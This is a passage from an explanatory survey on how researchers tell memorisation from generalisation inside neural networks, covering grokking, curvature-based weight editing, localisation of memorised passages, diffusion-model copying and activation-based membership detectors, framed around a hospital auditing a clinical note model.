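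A model can be right to rely on an odd input. Suppose a laboratory machine reads too high by an amount that changes from day to day, and the record includes a calibration value equal to that amount. The best model subtracts the calibration value from the reading. An attribution method will give the calibration value a large score even though the value has no connection with any disease, and removing it would make the model worse. Clark and colleagues point out that attribution alone can't distinguish this case from a shortcut. The auditor also has to know how the data were produced and whether the relationship will hold where the hospital plans to use the model.

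An auditor can conclude very little from a map that looks right. Some of DeGrave and colleagues' heatmaps highlighted the lungs, even though the models owed most of their performance to shortcuts. A sensible map for one patient doesn't rule out a shortcut for another, and a cue such as blur has no distinct place on the map. A sensible map is even weaker evidence that the model hasn't fitted noise. If the hospital's model has learned a mistyped code, the map for that note may highlight the patient's real symptoms without indicating that the code is wrong.

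## Can a network's internal structure show whether it has memorised or learned a rule?

A model that assigns the right code to a note from its training data may have applied something like a medical rule, or it may have memorised the code for that note. The heatmap can look the same either way. If applying a rule and recalling a memorised code use the weights differently, an auditor could tell them apart by examining the weights and activations directly. Researchers first tried this on networks small enough, and tasks simple enough, for them to work out the rule in full.

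### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, where the count returns to zero after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all its training pairs right but still did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose abruptly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

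The team then worked out from the weights what the finished network computes. It places the numbers around a circle, so that adding two numbers means adding two angles, and a full turn takes care of the return to zero. For inputs a and b, each possible answer c gets a score close to

Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), summed over k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

Every term equals 1 when c is the right answer. A single wave with k = 1 would score the next number almost as high, at 0.998, but the five waves have different values at wrong answers. If they had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the next number about −2. Removing any one of these five frequencies from the output made the network perform much worse, while removing everything else cut its loss by 70%.

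Once they knew the rule, the researchers could measure how much of it was present at any earlier point in training. "Restricted loss" is the network's loss when only the five frequencies remain in its output, so it falls as the rule forms. "Excluded loss" is the loss on the training pairs when the five frequencies are removed. A low excluded loss means the network has memorised the pairs, because it can answer without the rule.

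For the first 1,400 passes, the network only memorised. From 1,400 to 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while training and test loss stayed flat. Test loss dropped only between 9,400 and 14,000, when weight decay removed the memorised solution. Someone testing the network from outside at pass 8,000 would have seen only memorisation, even though most of the rule was already in the weights.

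The hospital could not use either measure, because nobody has a formula for pneumonia to look for in the weights. Nanda and colleagues say their measures are specific to small networks on one task, and they could not predict when the jump would come. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, notes that researchers typically derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) applies the two losses to another task, which is possible because the correct answers there form a known checkerboard pattern.

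### Storing data points before features

*Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023) examines what memorisation looks like inside a network when there is no formula to find. The toy network receives a list of 10,000 numbers, nearly all of them zero, compresses it into two numbers, and is trained to rebuild the original list from those two. Each entry in the list is a "feature", meaning a property that varies from one example to another. The two numbers can be plotted as a point, so the researchers could see what the network had stored.

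With few training examples, the network spaced the examples evenly around a circle and gave the features no clear arrangement. With many examples, it placed five of the features at the corners of a pentagon and largely ignored the other 9,995. With intermediate amounts of data, the arrangement was messy and test loss was highest. Adding data therefore made the network worse before making it better, a pattern known as double descent.

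The paper puts a number on the difference. If hᵢ is the point where the network stores example i, and ĥᵢ is the same point scaled to length 1, the example's dimensionality is

Dᵢ = |hᵢ|² / Σⱼ (ĥᵢ · hⱼ)².

An example's dimensionality is the share of the available space that it has to itself. For four examples at right angles on a circle, the sum in the formula is 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 2, so each has a dimensionality of ½, and together they use up both dimensions. The same formula works for features. In a network that has memorised, the examples have high dimensionality and the features low, while in a network that has generalised, some features have high dimensionality instead.

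Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher who repeated the experiment for the same publication, found the same three stages, though they began at different dataset sizes. In his runs, the network switched to storing features once each feature had appeared about ten times. He also repeated one example five times in a set of 30,000, and the network stored it alongside four features, in the place where the fifth would have gone. A model that otherwise generalises well might similarly store a note that a doctor pasted into several records. In *More findings on memorization and double descent*, Marius Hobbhahn reproduced the double descent with a tenth as many features. Henighan and colleagues left open whether any of this applies to real models, where nobody has a list of the true features to compare the stored records with.

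### Switching off neurons

An older measure can be used without any knowledge of rules or features. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, reasoned that a network that memorises has to use more of its capacity, so random damage should reduce its accuracy more. They switched off increasing numbers of randomly chosen units, either single neurons or groups of them, and plotted training accuracy against the share switched off. Networks that had fitted random labels lost accuracy much sooner than networks trained on true labels.

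The relationship also held when all the labels were correct. The researchers trained 192 image networks on CIFAR-10 with 96 combinations of settings. The area under the damage curve can be computed without test data, yet it had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy. When they used this area to choose among 48 random combinations, they picked one of the best five 83% of the time, and their choice was on average one percentage point less accurate than the best.

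This is useful for comparing similar networks, but much less so for judging a single one. Common training techniques change the curve. For example, dropout, which switches off random units during training, makes even a network that has memorised random labels look robust until the share of units disabled exceeds the share dropped in training. The hospital has one model and no comparable ones, so it could not say what area would be too small. It can instead measure overfitting directly on the new notes it has.

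Morcos and colleagues also found that units that respond strongly to a single class were no more important to the network's accuracy than units that respond to many. So an auditor who finds a neuron that is active only for pneumonia notes still has to switch it off to learn whether the model depends on it.

### What came after the toy models

In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 113, with up to 80% of the training answers replaced by random wrong ones. When they kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights, accuracy on unseen pairs became nearly perfect. The part they had filtered out mostly reproduced the wrong answers. The network had therefore learned the rule from mostly false data, but its outputs alone did not show this because it had also memorised the errors.

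The filter works because the researchers knew the rule consists of waves. They also tried a more general approach, keeping only the whole neurons that ranked as most important. This helped a little when few labels were wrong, but much less than the filter did. Most neurons seem to carry some of both the rule and the noise, so an engineer could not expect to repair such a model by deleting the neurons that memorise.

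A second finding by Liu and Lu casts doubt on a standard remedy, which is to stop training before the model starts fitting errors. In their networks, accuracy on the false labels rose slightly earlier than accuracy on the true ones. They saw the same order in a network that reads handwritten digits. The training used the whole dataset for every update, which language model training does not do.

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for the shift to generalisation in a real language model, OLMoE. It has 7 billion weights and is a "mixture of experts", in which each layer sends a piece of text to a few of its many sub-networks. They tracked these routes across ten checkpoints saved during training. After the loss on a group of training passages had levelled off, the routes for different passages kept becoming more alike, and performance on benchmarks improved. Across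 four subjects, benchmark accuracy correlated with the average difference between routes at −0.93 to −0.98, while training loss was a poor guide to accuracy.

Those correlations were calculated from fewer than ten checkpoints, because the team left out the early ones, and any two quantities that drift steadily during training will correlate strongly over so few points. Li and colleagues also count a passage as memorised once its loss is low and stable, which would include the hospital's stock discharge advice. The measure may help a developer judge whether further training is worthwhile, but it does not identify memorised records.

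### Curvature and the weights that few records use

The most developed method for separating memorised from general structure in a trained language model comes from Goodfire, an interpretability company. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) starts with how the loss changes when the weights move slightly from their trained values. Moving the weights a small distance d along a direction with curvature c raises the loss by about ½cd². The same small movement therefore raises the loss much more in a sharply curved direction than in a flat one.

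Computing all the curvatures of a large model directly is impossible in practice, because the table of them has as many entries as the square of the number of weights. The team uses an approximation called K-FAC, which treats each weight matrix W separately. It runs sample text through the model, about 20 million tokens in this case, and records two lists of numbers at each token. The first, a, contains the activations that enter the matrix. The second, g, contains the gradients at its outputs, which give the rate at which the loss changes as each output changes. Averaging over the sample gives two matrices:

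A = E[aaᵀ] and G = E[ggᵀ].

These are the covariance matrices of the activations and the gradients, except that K-FAC does not subtract the means. The curvature for the weight from input j to output i is roughly the average of aⱼ² times the average of gᵢ². It is large only if the input is often strongly active and the output often matters to the loss. The gradients use words drawn from the model's own predictions, so the calculation needs no labels.

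Inputs are usually correlated, so the method replaces individual inputs with the eigenvectors of A, which are uncorrelated combinations of inputs. Each has an eigenvalue μⱼ, its average squared activation. The method replaces the outputs in the same way with the eigenvectors of G, which have eigenvalues λᵢ. It then rewrites W as a grid of coefficients Cᵢⱼ, one for each pair of output and input directions, and gives each pair a "curvature mass" of λᵢμⱼ. It keeps pairs in descending order of mass until they make up a chosen fraction of the total, sets the remaining coefficients to zero, and converts the grid back into an ordinary weight matrix.

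If a matrix has two inputs and two outputs, G has eigenvalues 4 and 1, and A has eigenvalues 3 and 1, then the total mass is (4 + 1) × (3 + 1) = 20. The coefficients in the last column are invented for the example.

| Output eigenvalue | Input eigenvalue | Curvature mass | Running share of total | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 12 | 60% | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 80% | 0.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 95% | 1 |
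| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 3 |

A cut at 60% keeps only the first of the four pairings, a cut at 75% keeps the first two, and a cut at 90% keeps the first three. All three cuts remove the fourth pairing, even though it has the largest coefficient, because the method ranks weights by how much the loss depends on them across the whole sample, regardless of their size.

Earlier research had found that memorised records are sharply curved, but each has its own sharp direction, which looks almost flat when the curvature is averaged over all records. Suppose the hospital's model has stored one patient's note along a direction that no other note uses, and that the curvature for this note is 500. A shift of 0.1 raises the loss on the note by 2.5, which is enough to stop the model from reciting it accurately. Averaged over 50,000 notes, however, the curvature is only 500/50,000 = 0.01. A direction that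 every note uses, perhaps one that helps to form grammatical sentences, might have a curvature of only 1 for each note, but its average is also 1, a hundred times higher.

A direction that is flat on average is therefore one that few records use. It may store memorised text, but a direction that stores a sound rule about a rare disease would look much the same.

### What the edit removed

Merullo and colleagues ran their first test on an image model with 86 million weights. They trained it on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, after giving random labels to 10% of the training images, as in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues. They then edited its first and last layers, keeping 75% of the curvature mass. The edit reduced the share of false labels the model reproduced from 81.6% to 3.5%, and raised the share of those images it labelled correctly from 10.5% to 66.5%. Accuracy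 on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. A model trained without false labels reached 77.2%, so the edit recovered slightly less than half of the lost accuracy.

This is the section's clearest evidence on noise-fitting. The model had learned what most of the mislabelled images showed, and the errors were stored in weights that could be removed without retraining.

For language, the team used OLMo-2 7B, an open model with published training data. They collected 1,000 passages that the model could recite, each with a 64-token prompt and a 48-token continuation. They used half to choose the settings and half to test the result. A second test set held 512 famous quotations, for which the model had to produce the last eight tokens. The final edit changed three of the 32 layers and kept 60% of the curvature mass in the matrices it altered. The table compares this edit with BalancedSubnet and singular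 value decomposition (SVD). BalancedSubnet uses a list of passages to learn which weights to switch off. SVD ranks directions by how strongly the matrix amplifies them and needs no data.

| OLMo-2 7B | Exact recitation, held-out passages | Exact recitation, quotations | Perplexity on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
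| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |

The quotations are the more interesting test because they differ in kind from the passages used to choose the settings. BalancedSubnet left most of them intact, while the curvature edit removed most of them without having been given any. The model must therefore store different kinds of memorised text in partly similar ways.

It is less certain that curvature is the best way to find it. On this model, SVD did about as well without gradients or a sample of text. The curvature edit was clearly better on the 1-billion-weight version, where it left 27.7% of the quotations, compared with 39.6% for SVD. It was also clearly better on the image model, where SVD raised accuracy on new images to only 67.8%.

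The edit also damaged some of the model's abilities. Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts ordinary text less well, rose by 20%. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, accuracy fell from 67.5% to 44.7%. In one problem, the edited model set out the same steps as before but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, accuracy fell from 78.0% to 64.8% when the model had to answer from memory, but only from 76.0% to 72.0% when it was given the relevant article. Recall of rare facts fell most. Accuracy on the heads of companies dropped by 78% relative to the original model, while accuracy on facts such as a country's largest city hardly changed. Accuracy rose on some logic tasks, including evaluating true-or-false expressions, where it went from 76.4% to 81.2%.

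A hospital could hardly accept these losses in a model that drafts summaries containing doses and uncommon drugs. *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, Goodfire's own explanation of the work, calls the method "heavy-handed" and warns that it may miss some memorised examples.

The recitation figures may also be too favourable, since they come from greedy decoding. When Merullo and colleagues shifted the starting position of the prompts, the edited model recited an average of 13.3 tokens, up from 6.6. They do not claim to have erased anything, and they expect that further training could bring some of the text back.

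### Curvature as an audit tool

An auditor wants to know what the model has memorised, and there is less evidence that the method can show this than that it can stop recitation. At one layer of OLMo-2 7B, memorised passages activated the flattest half of the directions 23% more strongly than ordinary text did, and ordinary text activated the most curved tenth 26% more strongly. These are averages over many passages, and the two groups could still overlap so much that the measure would be little help in judging whether any one note was memorised.

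The auditor also needs examples of memorised text. Calculating curvature requires no labels, but the researchers tried many combinations of layers and cut-offs and chose the settings by checking which ones stopped the model from reciting known passages. They hope that later versions will not need this step. The hospital could find memorised passages by running extraction tests on its own notes or by planting canaries. If it found none, it would have no way to choose the settings.

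The flat directions support arithmetic and the recall of rarely mentioned facts as well as memorised text. Merullo and colleagues cannot say whether the model has memorised its sums or computes them with precise mechanisms that few other tasks use. *CurvDelta* (2026) confines new training to the same flat directions to avoid disturbing what a model already does, and reports gains in mathematics and programming. If a model can acquire skills like these in flat directions, activity there is weak evidence that it is reciting memorised text.

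The method looks most promising for finding wrong labels. Suppose 1,000 of the hospital's 50,000 notes carry a mistyped code that the model has learned. The auditor edits a copy of the model and lists every note whose predicted code changes. Suppose the prediction changes for 65% of the mistyped notes, roughly the rate at which the image model recovered true labels, and for 5% of the rest. The list will then contain 650 errors among 3,100 notes. A clerk who checked it would find an error in about one note in five, compared with one in fifty in a random sample. The 5% is a guess, and whether the exercise is worthwhile depends on the true figure. Many of the false alarms would probably be correctly coded patients with rare diseases.

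In image generators too, a measure that helps judge a whole model may not help judge a single record. Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, measured a different curvature, which is how sharply the loss bends when the image changes and the weights stay fixed. They trained models on small sets of photographs until nearly all the models produced only copies of their training images. Loss on held-out images kept falling, so the usual check for overfitting did not reveal the copying. In models trained on photographs of faces, the average curvature for training images and for held-out images diverged at about the point where copying rose sharply. But the curvature of a single image did not predict how often the model would copy it. A privacy reviewer could use such a measure to decide that a model needs closer inspection,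 but would still have to find the affected patients by other means.

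## Where is memorised text held in a model, and can an auditor find it?

The curvature edit weakened recitation in general by removing weights that few records use. An auditor who has extracted one patient's note wants a narrower edit. If particular components produce that note, an engineer could disable them and leave the rest of the model unchanged. Researchers call the search for such components localisation.

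### Three ways to look for a component

Gradient attribution takes the least compute of these methods. The auditor runs the note through the model, measures the loss on the part the model reproduces, and computes how fast that loss would change with each weight. The auditor then shortlists the heads and layers with large gradients. These are only candidates, because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, and switching a component off is a large change.

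Activation patching tests a component more directly by copying its activations from one run of the model into another. Suppose the prompt "Mrs Aldous was discharged on" makes the model reproduce "warfarin" from her note, while the same prompt with another name produces "aspirin". The auditor scores each run by how much more strongly the model predicts "warfarin" than "aspirin", and gets 6 with her name and −2 with the other. Copying one head's activations from the first run into the second raises the second run's score from −2 to 4, which restores (4 − (−2)) / (6 − (−2)) = 75% of the difference.

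An auditor can also copy in the other direction, from the run with the wrong name into the run with the right one, to see what breaks the recall. The two tests can give different results. If two heads each carry the patient's name and either is enough, restoring one brings back "warfarin", but disrupting one changes nothing. An auditor who ran only the second test would wrongly rule out both heads.

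The final check is ablation, in which the auditor switches off the suspected components, usually by setting their activations to zero or to an average value, and sees whether the model stops reciting the note. The auditor also needs to check that switching off the same number of random components leaves the note intact, and that switching off the suspected components leaves other text intact. If disabling ten neurons stops the model from reciting one note and 40 others, that note isn't stored in those neurons.

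### One paragraph in GPT-Neo

Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, applied these ideas to GPT-Neo 125M, an open model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They took 13,450 passages of 100 tokens from the model's training data and prompted it with the first 50 tokens of each. The model reproduced the remaining 50 tokens exactly for 442 passages.

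One of these is a sign-up form for *The D.C. Brief*, a newsletter from the magazine TIME. The prompt asks the reader to subscribe and enter an email address, and the model continues word for word with the terms for unsubscribing and a privacy notice. The researchers replaced each token of the prompt in turn with a random one. Replacing "email", about 20 tokens before the end of the prompt, shortened the exact match by 45 tokens. With the prompt altered, the model still wrote fluent text about a weekly newsletter, but not the memorised text.

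The team then compared gradients for memorised and other passages. Memorised passages had smaller gradients overall, as expected for text the model already predicts well, but a larger share of their gradient was in the lower layers, nearest the input. To isolate what was specific to memorised text, the researchers used an objective that raises the loss on a memorised passage while keeping the model's predictions on other passages the same. Attention head 2 in layer 1 stood out. On the newsletter form, it attends to "Washington", "Subscribe" and "email". Across the whole collection, it attended more to rarer tokens, with a correlation of −0.97 between attention and token frequency. Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model may use a passage's rare words as a signature for looking it up.

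However, an auditor could not use this head to detect memorised text. The correlation holds across all the passages, memorised or not, so the head attends to rare words in any text. Activation patching pointed to other components.

They also tested whether adjusting the high-gradient weights could remove text. Adjusting only the top 0.1% of weights suppressed the memorised passages at least as well as adjusting all of them, while adjusting a random 0.1% did not work. This is good evidence about where to edit, but weaker evidence about where the text is held, because the researchers had chosen the weights with the most immediate effect on the recitation, and these were bound to do better than random ones. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase and Bansal, 2023) found that editing weights can change a fact in a language model even when localisation methods suggest the fact is stored elsewhere.

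### Circuits that start and continue a recitation

Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, looked for whole circuits in the same model. They treated the model as a network of about 32,500 connections between its parts and asked how few could account for memorised text. They found 4,047 Wikipedia passages that the model recited perfectly, then shortened each prompt until the model's output departed from the memorised text.

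The researchers built two tests from these turning points. The first is about how a recitation starts. After a shortened prompt about a South Korean fencer, the model writes "who", although the training text has a full stop there. The researchers paired this prompt with a similar, non-memorised one about a sprinter, where the model does write a full stop. The second test is about how a recitation continues. It uses the same shortened prompt twice, once followed by the next token from the training text and once by the token the model chose.

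Patching every connection separately would take thousands of runs, so the study used attribution patching. This method takes the difference in a connection's activation between the two runs and multiplies it by the gradient of the output. The study's version averages the gradient over several steps between the two inputs, as Integrated Gradients does.

A circuit of 141 connections, or 0.43% of the total, reproduced 95% of the effect in the first test. In the second test, a circuit of 14 connections reproduced 98%. The larger circuit also worked on the second test, where disrupting it cut the model's accuracy on the memorised token from 97% to about 13%. The smaller one reproduced only 41% of the effect in the first test. Both circuits could block recitation in other kinds of text. Disrupting the 14 connections reduced accuracy on memorised tokens from 77.6% to 10.2% in program code and from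 86.4% to 20.5% in emails. Inducing recitation with them was harder, and on web pages accuracy rose only from 5.2% to 23.8%.

The 14-connection circuit probably reveals less than these figures suggest. The two prompts in the second test differ only in their last token, so a circuit that just carries the last token to the output would pass, and disrupting it would change the next word in any text. Lasy and colleagues were themselves sceptical of such a small circuit. Both circuits also performed poorly when the researchers replaced activations with zeros or averages instead of values from the paired prompt, though zeros and averages may be too unlike normal activations for the model to process.

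Attribution patching is an approximation, and this search covered only one small model. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that most circuit analysis covers a single model, often a single checkpoint, so nobody knows whether the circuit exists in a larger version or one trained from a different random start. The hospital would have to repeat the search on its own model.

Lasy and colleagues hypothesise that a small circuit may trigger recitation, while the text itself is spread through the model. This would explain why their circuits were easy to disrupt even though Stoehr and colleagues found memorised passages hard to dislodge.

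### Guessed and recalled text

All of this assumes that a model has memorised any training passage it reproduces. Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) argue in *Guess or Recall?* that models guess a significant proportion of extractable passages. They count an extractable passage as guessed if its beginning largely determines the rest, for instance because the passage repeats a phrase or continues a numbered list, and as recalled otherwise.

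To test whether the distinction between guessed and recalled passages corresponds to anything inside the model, the researchers trained image classifiers on the attention patterns of three Pythia models, with 2.8 to 12 billion weights, to tell guessed, recalled and non-memorised passages apart. The classifiers' F1 score, which falls with both missed cases and false alarms, was at least 89% for every class, compared with 33% for random guessing. Under an earlier four-class scheme, which put passages that are rare in the training data in their own class, the lowest score was 64.7%. The attention patterns gave no sign that the models memorise rare and heavily duplicated passages in different ways.

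Some of the classifiers' success may come from the text itself. Repeated phrases leave diagonal lines in an attention pattern, so a classifier can recognise repetitive text without detecting anything about how the model stores it. Dentan and colleagues also applied a form of Guided Backpropagation to the classifiers, and placed guessing mainly in the lower layers and recall in the last ones. Guided Backpropagation had failed Adebayo and colleagues' test with random weights. Ablating those layers would be a better test, and Dentan and colleagues suggest it as future work.

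The result also affects how to interpret head 2 in layer 1 of GPT-Neo. Dentan and colleagues count 54% of the passages in the GPT-Neo study as program code, which is easy to continue because its syntax is strict. The head may therefore have more to do with guessing text than with recalling it.

An auditor's extraction count can include text that the model could predict without having memorised it. Suppose the hospital's model correctly completes 300 of 10,000 training notes. The auditor could report an extraction rate of 3%, but many of the 300 may be standard discharge advice. To check, the hospital fine-tunes a second copy of the original model on different notes from the same wards and gives it the same prompts. If the copy completes 210 of the 300 without having seen them, only the other 90 are evidence of memorisation. The model from before fine-tuning would be an easier control to use,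 but it hasn't learned the hospital's stock phrases, so it would complete fewer notes and lead the auditor to overestimate memorisation.

In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) continued training Pythia models from a saved checkpoint, once with certain passages inserted and once without, and compared the results token by token. The model trained without the passages correctly predicted about 25% of the tokens that the other model reproduced.

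Counting exact matches can understate a leak as well as exaggerate it. In a 50-token continuation of a patient's note, the only sensitive part may be the drug and the dose. A model that gets both right but gets a preposition wrong has leaked them, yet the note won't count as a match. A better approach is to look at the tokens that a model trained on the note gets right and a model not trained on it gets wrong.

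The same caution applies to passages that a model seems to have memorised after seeing them once. Huang and colleagues inspected such cases in a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights. They classed 54% as templates whose variable parts were usually in the prompt, 21% as variants of other text in the training data, 17% as repeating or numbered sequences, and 8% as combinations of common patterns. The variants matter most for a privacy review, because a search for exact copies will treat a patient's history as unique if a doctor pasted it into five notes with different spacing.

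They also inserted passages into the training data once and measured how much the model retained. With 128 examples in each weight update, the 6.9-billion-weight model reproduced at most about 12 tokens. It reproduced longer stretches when the batches were smaller, and fine-tuning usually passes over the data several times, so this result offers the hospital little reassurance.

### Testing the localisation methods

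A method for finding memorised text is hard to evaluate because nobody knows where the model stores the text. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, approached this in two ways. The first was to choose the storage location themselves. They took 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, after the models' training data ended. For each sentence, they picked a small random set of weights and trained only those until the model had memorised it. They then measured recall, the share of the neurons attached to those weights that a localisation method found. For example, suppose 100 of a model's 10,000 neurons hold the sentence and a method selects 100 neurons. If 60 of those are correct, recall is 60%, whereas random choice would find one on average.

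The second test used text that models had memorised in ordinary training. The researchers switched off the neurons that a method had linked to one passage, then measured how much of that passage and how much of the others the model could no longer reproduce.

The five methods ranked in the same order on both tests. The best, Hard Concrete, comes from research on shrinking networks and learns which neurons to switch off. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off the 0.5% of neurons it chose made the model forget 57.7% of the target's memorised tokens on average. But no method could erase only the target, because the neurons also contributed to other memorised passages. An engineer who disabled them to protect one patient would also change the model's behaviour on other text.

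The first test is easier than a real audit, because the researchers had forced each sentence into a small set of weights. Ordinary training adjusts all the weights, so memorised text may have no comparable location to find.

Huang and colleagues give reasons to think that memorised text often isn't held in one place. They took prompts that made a model recite memorised text, replaced the activations at one token and layer with those from random text, and checked which recited tokens changed. Many of the recited tokens depended on the prompt, but others depended only on nearby words, as a closing bracket depends on the opening one. No single activation in the prompt encoded the whole passage.

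Next, the researchers copied activations from the model that had seen a passage into its twin that had not. This could make the twin produce the next one or two memorised tokens, but almost never four. In most layers, more than half of the successful copies still worked when the twin did that layer's calculation with its own weights, which had never been trained on the passage. Recitation therefore relied partly on computations the model had learned for ordinary language. In a few low layers, only about 30% of the successful copies still worked. Those layers probably hold something specific to the passage, which fits Stoehr and colleagues' finding about gradients, but the researchers couldn't isolate it even there.

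They also retested methods for removing memorised text, including the one that adjusts 0.1% of the weights. They used GPT-Neo 125M again and tried about 1,000 variations of each prompt, cutting off its beginning, extending it further into the passage or swapping a word for a similar one. After treatment by the two methods that adjust weights, the model still recited 22% of the passages in full when given the original prompts, and 56% when given the variations. Switching off neurons was more robust to the variations, with the average longest match rising only from 4 tokens to 14, but it often made the model repeat itself. A developer who tests a repair only with the prompt that revealed the problem will therefore overestimate how much the repair removed.

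### Image generators

Text-to-image models allow a sharper version of the same test. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps, guided by a caption. Another network first turns the caption into a list of numbers called an embedding, and cross-attention heads connect the caption to parts of the image. With some captions, the model produces a near-exact copy of a training image.

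In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) looked for the neurons responsible for memorisation. Their method, NeMo, picks out neurons in the cross-attention layers that are unusually active on a memorised caption, checks their influence on the copying, and switches them off. In *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*, Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026) looked for whole attention heads instead. They score each head by how much its attention changes when they remove the caption. For memorised images, a few heads in the first four of the 16 cross-attention layers score much higher than the rest.

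Ablation supported this. Switching off the three highest-scoring heads in each of the four layers greatly reduced copying, while switching off three random heads reduced it moderately and switching off the three lowest-scoring heads had almost no effect. Removing only the part of a head's output that comes from the caption lowered the average similarity to the training image from 0.51 to 0.16 in Stable Diffusion v1.4, and lowered the match between image and caption from 0.30 to 0.26.

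The chosen heads contained 61.4% of the neurons that NeMo had identified, and 77.1% of those in the first four layers. Since each layer has eight heads, choosing three per layer at random would capture 37.5% on average. The two methods agree well beyond chance, though both rely on unusual responses to the same captions. Copying isn't confined to the early layers. Treating only the other 12 layers lowered similarity to 0.22, but with a much larger drop in the match with the caption.

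Lian and colleagues' scores can also flag memorised captions, catching 78% of them on Stable Diffusion v1.4 at a 1% false positive rate. However, the memorised captions came from the model's training data and the non-memorised ones from other collections, so the detector may partly have picked up differences between the sources, as many early membership tests did. On Stable Diffusion 3, a newer model that memorises less, the team found only 32 captions suitable for testing their repair method.

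Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025), who include NeMo's developers, present the case against locality in *Finding Dori*. They tested whether an image was still in the model after pruning, which removes the weights or neurons that a method has identified. They adjusted the caption's embedding for 50 steps to try to make the model reproduce the image. After pruning with NeMo, the model reproduced 20% of memorised images from their captions and 99% from the adjusted embeddings. After pruning with Wanda, another method, the figures were 0% and 72%.

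With enough adjustment, an embedding could in principle make the model reproduce any picture, memorised or not. But in a test on images the model hadn't memorised, fifty steps of adjustment produced almost no copies, and reliable copying took more than 500. The pruned models must therefore have kept much of the memorised images.

Kowalczuk and colleagues also started from 100 random embeddings for one image, and all of them led to copies. The activations from these embeddings differed about as much as those for different memorised images, and the pruning methods chose different weights depending on the embedding. This is weaker evidence than the failed pruning, because some of the layers they measured compute a simple linear function of the embedding. Scattered embeddings will give scattered activations in those layers regardless of where the model stores the image.

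Retraining the whole model on many adjusted embeddings did work. The targets were similar but non-identical pictures. Afterwards the same attack recovered only 2% of the images, and image quality did not suffer. Retraining only a small set of added weights failed.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Lian and colleagues tested their repair with the known captions, and their ablations are good evidence that a few heads carry the signal from such a caption to the copied image. Kowalczuk and colleagues showed that blocking similar routes leaves the image in place for another input to reach. Their attack would probably still recover many images after Lian and colleagues' repair, because that repair doesn't change the model's weights at all. (There is also a third sense of "local": Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Local Memorization in Diffusion Models via Bright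 Ending Attention*, use attention to find which region of a generated picture is a copy.)

The attack needs the training image, so it measures what the model retains more than what an outsider could extract. An auditor with access to the training data can use the attack to measure retention, with non-memorised images as a control. For a language model, the auditor can instead vary the prompts, as Huang and colleagues did, but this is a rougher test because it searches only near the original prompt.

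## Do internal signals reveal whether a record was in the training data?

An auditor may be able to tell whether a model was trained on a particular note without finding where the model stores it. This requires only that the model process notes from its training data differently from new ones, in a way the auditor can measure.

A model's outputs don't always show whether it has memorised a record. Suppose a hospital's model predicts two notes equally well, one because it consists of stock phrases and the other because the model has memorised it. A loss test can't separate them because their losses are the same. But the model might settle on the next word of the memorised note after a few layers and need all its layers for the other note. Someone who can read the activations at every layer could see that difference. Several recent detectors are based on this hypothesis and have high reported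 scores, but the tests behind the highest scores have a flaw that makes those scores hard to interpret.

### Two detectors that read activations

*Neural Breadcrumbs* (Makhija, Arivazhagan and colleagues, 2026) describes memTrace, a detector developed at Amazon. It runs a text through the model and calculates summary numbers, or features, at each layer. Some describe attention, such as its entropy, which is low when a head concentrates on few words. A head that spreads its attention evenly over four words has an entropy of 2 bits, while one that puts 97% on one word and 1% on each of the others has about 0.24 bits. Other features measure how confident the model's prediction is at each layer, how far a token's list of numbers moves from one layer to the next, and how many of those numbers are close to zero. For Pythia-1B, which has 16 layers, memTrace calculates 2,085 features: 705 for attention,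 650 for confidence, 431 for changes between layers and 299 others.

The researchers then trained a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, to tell members from non-members using these features. Its AUC averaged 0.85 on popular benchmarks. One of them, MIMIR, takes members from the training split of the Pile, the public dataset used to train the Pythia models, and non-members from the test split. On MIMIR's Wikipedia articles, memTrace scored 0.89 for Pythia-1B, while nine other methods scored 0.52 or lower. Features from the middle layers were the most informative and those from the last layer less so, as one would expect if the signal fades before the output.

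The team had reasoned that the model's confidence would be steadier on text from its training data, but its confidence fluctuated more on that text. They suggest that the model becomes extremely confident at a few "hot-spots" in text it was trained on. That may be right, but they devised this explanation after seeing the result, so it supports the hypothesis less than a successful prediction would have.

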